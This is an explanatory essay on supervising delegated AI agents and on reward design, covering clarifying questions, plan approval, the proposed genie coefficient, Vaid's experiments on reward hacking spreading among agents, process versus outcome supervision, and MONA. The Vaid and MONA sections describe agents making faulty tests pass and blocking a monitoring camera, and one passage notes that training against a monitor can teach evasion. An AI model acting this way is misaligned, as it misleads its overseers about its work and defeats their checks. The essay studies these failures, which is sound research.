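Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33 per cent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models still did worse when requirements came in pieces, from about 14 percentage points worse for Luna to 22 for Qwen. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the loss also persists when models can look up documents.

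The models seem capable of doing better when a request comes in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes their worse performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), a copy of a small model that saw the complete request taught another copy that saw it in pieces. After this training, the small models did 92 to 100 per cent as well with divided requests as with complete ones.

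### Delegates that ask questions

When a request lacks a detail, a model could reply with a question instead of a guess. Ordinary training discourages this because it rewards each reply on its own, and a question looks less helpful than a full answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a second model simulated the user for a few more turns, and this was repeated to produce several continuations. The reply's reward was the average score of these continuations. The score combined success at the task with how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

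In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. The trained model begins with a question about which splitting method the user prefers.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the original model, which was only told to ask questions. Training improved performance by 18.5 per cent on average, but from a low base. The best trained version solved 16.5 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 per cent for the original model.

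In a further test, 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Among those who used the trained model, 57 per cent rated the finished document very good, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the original, though people's ratings of their own documents don't show whether the documents were better. Users of the trained model also finished about 10 per cent faster. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one complained that it repeated the same ones. A user of the trained model praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", so its questions did more than collect preferences people already had.

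Clarifying questions are unhelpful when the request is already clear. On a test containing both ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53 per cent of the ambiguous cases, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it answered 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, while GPT-4o answered 96 per cent directly. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the trained model does better only when more than about 38 per cent of requests are ambiguous. If a missed question is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

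Newer tests score both kinds of mistake. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone, where an agent might, for instance, buy a game controller that doesn't fit the user's console. It measures what share of the details known only to the user the agent gets by asking, and what share of its questions obtain such a detail. An agent that asks eight questions to get four of five details scores 4/5 on the first measure and 4/8 on the second. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) separates agents that succeed because they found out what the user wanted from agents that succeed by a lucky guess.

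Even by asking good questions, an agent can learn from the user only what she knows. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a simulated user starts with an incomplete and possibly mistaken idea of what she needs. Each time the agent submits work that fails, she learns about one requirement it violates and revises her instructions. The test measures whether agents meet the real requirements while her instructions are still incomplete, which they can do by exploring their working files and running experiments.

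### Approving plans and actions

A person can also check a delegate's plan before the work starts, or approve each action as it comes up. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people and an AI assistant that ran six simulated errands. Participants could edit the assistant's plan, correct its actions, do both or do neither. The study used three errands for which the assistant's plan was sound and three for which it was faulty. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at three of the errands and at all six together.

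| Errand | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, wrong choice later) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Checking helped when it came at the stage where the assistant went wrong. The plan for the currency task combined two transactions in one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them, and only people who could edit the plan could prevent this. The plan for the trip was fine, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. People who reviewed its actions could catch this, although more than three quarters of the attempts still failed. The alarm task needed little correction, and people who edited its plan often made it worse. Across all six tasks, the differences in success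 were too small to be reliable.

Participants were poor judges of the plans. Between 80 and 89 per cent of those who could not edit the currency plan said they trusted it to give the right result, though it never worked. Most participants took an active part when they could. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once. Involvement also made the work more tiring.

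The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Better models make fewer errors for people to catch, so editing can become less worthwhile. In the groups that left the actions to the assistant, editing raised success by 10 points on the currency errand and lowered it by 20 on the alarms. At those rates, editing would raise overall success only if faulty plans were more than twice as common as sound ones. Two errands are too few to establish a general rate, but if people sometimes spoil sound plans by editing them, they will do more harm as sound plans become more common.

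### How people supervise a working agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for a newer agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users.

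Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely, because users who turn off approval can no longer refuse a bad action before it happens and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements. This suggests that users were mostly repairing their requests or the agent's work, and seldom changing their goals. Claude Code also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of its stops) and sometimes to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13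 per cent). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Claude itself categorised these cases, and the figures do not show whether it asked at the right moments.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results improved even as supervision decreased, presumably because the agent got better.

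### What an interruption costs and what it catches

A check is worth making if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *q* is the chance that the user notices, *L* is the loss she prevents by noticing now, and *c* is the cost of looking. Suppose one action in 20 is a mistake, the user notices one mistake in five, and each mistake she misses takes an hour to undo. A check then saves 36 seconds on average, so it isn't worth a minute of her time. If the mistake would cost her 50 hours, the same check saves half an hour.

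This favours having an agent stop and ask before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, rather than at regular intervals. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its public interface appeared irreversible. An agent that stopped only for those would ask about twice in 250 actions, if it could recognise them.

Asking less often may also keep users more attentive. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the actions, although he notes that it would still have missed 11 per cent of the cases under discussion. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Claude Code's users approve 93 per cent of permission requests.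 This figure alone does not show carelessness, because careful users would approve just as many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. To measure how carefully users check requests, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved.

A study by He and colleagues supports only part of the criticism that step-by-step approval creates trust without scrutiny. Reviewing plans or actions did not make people better at telling good work from bad, but those who reviewed reported no more trust in the assistant than people who did neither. A long record of approvals could still mislead someone else, such as a manager who takes it as proof that somebody checked the work.

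An agent might get its user to think more by asking her to choose between two approaches, since she can't answer that with "OK". He et al. did not test this.

### The genie coefficient

Some failures don't show in the result. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A user who saw only the confirmation would think everything had gone well.

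In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring how often agents behave like this. Their score would measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, but the score does not yet have a formula.

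They distinguish two kinds of genie. A *Dionysus genie*, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes a request literally and delivers something the user never wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change her phone number. A *golem genie* delivers what she wanted but disregards the harm it does along the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else in the queue. A draft or a question often reveals a Dionysus genie's mistake, because the user will object when she hears that her phone number would change. To catch a golem genie's mistake, she has to see how it is getting the ticket.

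Ordinary mistakes, such as giving figures for the wrong quarter, don't count as genie behaviour. Neither does harm caused by an outsider tricking the agent.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest testing agents in a closed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that no one can do honestly. Testers would run the same model with different tools and permissions to see which limits prevent bad behaviour. They would judge it by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent makes ten harmless misreadings in 100 errands, each with a weight of 1, and another makes a single mistake with a weight of 50. The second agent makes fewer mistakes but has the worse weighted score, 50 against 10. The test would also have to penalise unhelpfulness, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to work or asking endless questions.

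Nobody appears to have published a genie coefficient for any system by early December 2026. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier (2026) wrote that nothing scores whether a system does what the user meant. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* measures part of it by scoring agents against requirements the user has not stated. Weighting failures by harm and deciding what a reasonable person would accept would be harder, because people would disagree about cases such as whether it is cheating for an agent to join a ticket queue from both a phone and a laptop.

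### When delegates see one another's work

Checking one delegate's work can also affect other delegates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied AI agents that could read their teammates' work. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most running on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

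Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but in teams 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In later rounds, the cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those who had seen only honest work.

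Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, 96 per cent copied it if it was labelled "accepted". When Vaid added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

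Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission, since changing it made such a difference. But even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat, agents could learn from it how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Removing rejected work from the shared record might therefore help more than labelling it, though Vaid has not tested this.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note from an honest agent in the shared record, rather than the chat, made almost no difference.

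Seeing a cheat accepted still affected agents later in the same conversation. On a new problem, where they could not see teammates' work, 70 per cent of these agents cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen a cheat accepted. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

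Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use.

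In these experiments, the mistake was in the request. Whoever wrote the faulty test needed to know it was wrong, and an honest agent would have reported the error. A cheating agent returned a program that passed every visible test, so the person checking the results had no reason to look at the test again.

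## Rewarding machines for steps or for results

The agents in Vaid's experiments had finished training before anyone gave them the faulty test. Developers also use feedback during training. A person who reviews a draft can decide how to respond to it, but in training, whatever earns a reward becomes more likely next time, whether or not the designer would approve of it. If she rewards an intermediate goal, the machine may pursue it at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve.

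*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way to train a machine by reward. At each step, the machine, or *agent*, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase its expected total reward. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 when it comes two steps later. An agent that gets no reward until it reaches the goal may take a very long time to learn anything, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

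### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

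Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a smaller example. An agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points when it moves forward and still loses 1 when it moves back, so it gains a point every time it does both. It scores highest by delaying its arrival for as long as it can. Without the bonus, it would lose 2 points on the same two moves, and the best policy would be to go straight to the goal.

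Research on monitoring progress found that people also tend to improve whatever they monitor. But a cyclist who counted the metres she had ridden toward a town would still know that she wanted to get there and would notice if she was riding in circles, whereas the agent was guided only by its rewards.

### Bonuses that cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, which Klassen's slides explain. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus the bonus

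*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. A bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and travels in a circle, passing points 80, 60 and 80 metres from the goal before returning to its start. Its four bonuses are +20, +20, −20 and −20, which sum to zero. If the designer had given a point for each metre gained and ignored each metre lost, the same lap would have earned 40 points.

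The bonuses cancel on any loop, because the agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. On any other route, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving a total of Φ(end) − Φ(start). Every route from the starting point to the goal therefore earns the same 100 points in bonuses, so the bonuses can't make a bad route look better than a good one.

The factor γ in the formula keeps this true when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 20 and back. If its bonus were simply the change in potential, it would gain 20 now and lose 20 one step later, which counts as only 18, so it would gain 2 overall on each loop. With the formula, the first bonus is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the second is −20, which counts as −18, so the two cancel.

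The theorem is that a policy is best with these bonuses exactly when it is best without them. The bonuses change every policy's value from a given state *s* by the same amount, −Φ(*s*), so nearly best policies also stay nearly best. When γ is 1, the theorem assumes that the agent always eventually reaches a final state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that a bonus must have this form for the guarantee to hold in general.

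This lets a designer reward intermediate goals safely. In one test Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose by the same amount with each flag collected, so the agent received credit for each flag only once and could not earn more by passing it again.

The theorem doesn't improve the original reward, though, so if that reward leaves out something the designer wants, the best policy still causes the losses that come from any incomplete proxy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy, and a reward for getting closer to the goal sometimes makes that policy harder to find.

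### When getting closer leads nowhere

People trying to escape from a Chinese finger trap pull their fingers apart, which tightens it. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use this example to explain why a measure of progress can lead away from the goal. They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes.

Their program generated small neural networks to steer the robots, tested each network in the maze, and bred new ones from those with the highest scores. In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the exit when its time ran out. This score fits the goal, since no robot can score higher than one that has reached the exit. If the potential is minus the distance to the exit, the bonuses of Ng and colleagues would add up to the same score over a run, apart from a constant.

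The other version scored robots by novelty and ignored the exit. Each robot's score was the average squared distance from where it finished to the nearest places where others had finished. If the three nearest were 1, 2 and 3 units away, the score would be (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stopped in a dead end where many others had finished scored almost nothing, even if it was near the exit. As a control, a third version gave robots random scores.

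| Maze | Scored by nearness to exit | Scored by novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed 18,274 robot tests on average, compared with 56,334 for the search that rewarded nearness to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the true route led through places much further away. Rewarding nearness in that maze worked no better than choosing robots at random.

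Novelty search still checked whether each robot had reached the exit, so that the program could stop when one did. Lehman and Stanley kept this feedback about the outcome and removed only the misleading feedback about progress.

Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so robots could finish somewhere new by wandering off into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding nearness solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. So novelty had helped because the walls left few ways to be different, and because they had defined "different" by where a robot finished, which was what mattered in a maze. Someone searching for novel business plans this way might keep finding new bad ones indefinitely. Researchers have since solved some misleading problems by splitting the objective into parts, without specially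 rewarding variety, so the problem may be using a single measure of distance more than having an objective at all.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before answering. Its trainers can reward it for the final answer alone, which researchers call *outcome supervision*, or for each step, which they call *process supervision*. Because judging every answer or step by hand is expensive, researchers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements.

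*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison, using primary-school arithmetic problems. The researchers trained one model to imitate worked solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision, and another by reinforcement learning, using only whether its final answers were correct. Each model then produced 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers chose one either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model trained to predict correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong and, among the right ones, the percentage whose solutions contained at least one faulty step.

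| Training and choice of solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions, reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Final answers only, reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |

The two kinds of training gave similar numbers of right answers, but the model trained on final answers reached them by bad reasoning more often. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he needs 12 masks for two days, but on the way it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", a mistake that nothing in its training had penalised.

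The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since they come from 200 solutions per model and the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent, for example, would be 7.9 if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7 if one was enough. Outcome supervision did need far less human work, because people had to write down only an answer of a few characters instead of a worked solution of several lines.

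Uesato and colleagues also found that the reward model trained on final answers had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that spotting a bad step was easier for it than solving the whole problem. When they trained the solver with this reward model instead of a direct check on the answer, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

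They caution that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' satisfaction might raise it by manipulating them. They advise using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and much more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained to predict these labels scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95 per cent each give a score of 0.60, but if one drops to 10 per cent, the score falls to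 0.06.

The researchers had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem, then used a reward model to pick one. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it did so for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions and found that labels for steps still worked better.

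They think this is because a label on the result doesn't show the learner where a solution went wrong. If a twelve-step solution fails, any of the steps could be responsible, whereas a label marking the seventh step as wrong shows where the error is. They also think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that study had too few step labels for the advantage to show.

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision inherently safer and conclude that it is also more effective in mathematics, though they leave open whether this holds in other fields. But they used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training can magnify a reward model's mistakes. If the reward model wrongly gives top marks to a strange kind of solution that appears once in a million, someone choosing among a hundred solutions will hardly ever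 meet it. In training, any such solution that turns up earns a high reward and becomes more common, so the model that writes the solutions may end up producing little else.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 learned from results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took the other course. To train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company used fixed rules to check whether an answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format, but it did not judge the reasoning itself.

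For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another. If *r* is an answer's reward, its *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right answers somewhat more likely, including any bad steps, and everything in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about 3.9. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Over many thousands of questions, steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely.

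The model's success rate on the AIME, a demanding American high school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these. DeepSeek had suspected that making a model follow human patterns of reasoning might keep it from finding better ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related argument that rewarding every step would have kept the model from learning to correct itself. That seems plausible, since a model has to make a mistake before it can correct it, but it would depend on how the step rewards treated mistakes that the model later corrected.

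DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the work developed, lists the reasons for giving up. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether one is correct. Using a learned model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining that model to keep up adds expense. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the same complaint about learned judges of final answers, so the company's main objection was to learned judges, whether they scored steps or final answers.

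In *Stop Summation* (2025), a step-scoring model rated each step of a solution, and training added the ratings together. The solver learned to produce more and more steps of general thinking and to avoid attempting a solution, since an attempt might contain mistakes. Ten harmless remarks worth 0.2 each, for instance, earn more than one correct calculation worth 1. This is much the same failure as the circling bicycle of 1998. The paper recommends judging a solution by its weakest step instead of by the sum, so that extra remarks earn nothing. In another trial, the method of comparing answers favoured those with fewer steps, and the solver learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which left the scoring model with no intermediate steps to check.

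Rewarding only results also had a drawback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning but had not asked for it, and discovered this by reading what the model wrote. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, although this slightly lowered performance. The new reward applied to part of the process, but a program could still calculate it by counting words.

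DeepSeek also used learned reward models for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer. It used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it found that training with them for longer led to reward hacking. Its success with outcome rewards is therefore good evidence that they work on problems with checkable answers, but little evidence that they work on other tasks.

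### Where the comparison stands in 2026

Neither method has replaced the other. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still reports that models that score steps improve reasoning more than models that score only the result, particularly in mathematics, though scoring the result is simpler to set up. But the strongest solvers seem to gain less from a separate scoring model. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that step-scoring models gave the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B little or no benefit, and could do worse than a majority vote over the solver's own answers.

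This may be because a solver trained on results learns to check steps for itself. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to think through a solution and then predict whether the answer was right. The model was rewarded only for correct predictions, yet it also became better at judging individual steps. This agrees with what Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022, and it should work best in fields like mathematics, where bad steps lead to bad answers. Such self-checking is still unreliable on hard problems. In one case that *Is PRM Necessary?* describes, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its 64 solutions to a competition problem, but only 10 of those 39 were correct.

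Researchers also disagree about whether a step's score should measure its logical correctness or its chance of leading to the right answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that these can differ. For example, writing "*x* + 1 = 1 + *x*" is always correct but seldom helps. Early on, Lightman and colleagues built solutions one step at a time from steps their labellers had approved, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that hardly moved toward an answer. Scoring steps by their chance of success avoids this, but it may give a high score to a bad step that happens to work.

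The case for scoring steps is stronger for agents that carry out long tasks. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains that a reward at the end arrives late and can reinforce mistakes if the task happens to turn out well. For example, an agent that books the right flight but emails the traveller's passport number to strangers would still get the full reward. However, an agent's actions are harder to judge than steps in algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers often have to estimate an action's value from the final outcome, so the action's score again depends on the result.

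That paper proposes using a program to check each step instead of training a model to judge it. If a step should produce a date, the program can confirm that it did. Such a check needs no human labels and is much harder to fool than a learned judge, but it only confirms that the output is a date, not that the date is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps learned step scores because they help a solver learn which steps mattered, but warns against using them as the main reward, since solvers can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

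The advice Uesato and colleagues gave in 2022 has mostly held up, with one addition. When a program can check everything a person wants from a result, rewarding the result works very well and avoids the trouble of scoring steps. When it can check only part, as with writing, advice and most delegated office work, feedback on steps supplies useful information. But a learned score for steps is itself a proxy, and training a machine to maximise it makes it a worse proxy.

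### Approving a step without waiting for its result

An agent can also exploit a reward through several steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this even if the designers would not recognise the exploit. The method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines two changes to ordinary training.

The agent is "myopic" because it learns to maximise only the reward for its present step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for later rewards, so training can reinforce an early step because it makes a later trick possible. In Klassen's small example, moving back loses the agent a point and is worthwhile only because it allows another rewarded move forward. An agent that maximised only its next reward would never move back, so it would reach the goal despite the faulty bonus.

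Such an agent would also never accept a loss now for a larger gain later, such as taking a detour round a wall. So an overseer judges how much each action is likely to help later and adds this judgement to the reward. If *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the overseer's approval, the agent maximises *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ for the present step. It can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

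In principle, this need not make the agent perform worse. Klassen notes in his slides that if the potential of every state equals the true value of being there, the bonuses already account for the future, and the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. An overseer with perfect judgement could do the same for an agent under MONA. How much performance is lost in practice depends on how far the overseer's judgement falls short of that.

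The overseer must base approval on what they expect an action to lead to, not on what they see it lead to. A person correcting her own request needs to see the consequences, but when a reward depends directly on consequences, an agent can learn to produce whichever ones score well. In one trial, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how well a fixed model completed the task after the agent's step, and the agent again learned to exploit the reward.

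The main experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote computer programs in two steps. First it wrote ten tests for the program a user wanted, and another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct. Then it wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Suppose the user wants a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the largest number is 5 in all ten tests, each test is correct, but a program that always answers "5" will pass them all.

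With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good, held-out tests. MONA used the same scores for each step but did not count the program's later success toward the first step, so writing easy tests brought no extra reward there. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests, so a developer who could see only the measured rewards would have chosen the worse model.

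The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training could improve it, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned. The experiment shows that the failure can happen and that MONA can prevent it, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary training.

In a simpler experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent looked. An agent in a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn 2 points before step penalties. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would earn 0.9; if blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes took 30, that would earn 1.7. Agents that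 looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the agent under MONA, with accurate approval for each step, pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task at all, but they still found a look-ahead setting at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

The drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. In Go this would make the agent play worse with no benefit in return, because the rules define winning completely. When a reward may be incomplete,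 a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that the systems of the time did not need MONA, and that developers should first try to detect reward hacking better. They warn, however, that training an agent against a monitor can teach it to escape detection instead of behaving well, which makes the monitor's reports less trustworthy.

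MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. An agent might also earn approval by making a bad step sound useful. The protection depends on where the designer divides the work. If the model had written its tests and its program in one step, the whole trick would have fitted inside that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, so a designer who wants to approve larger steps has to be better at finding their flaws.
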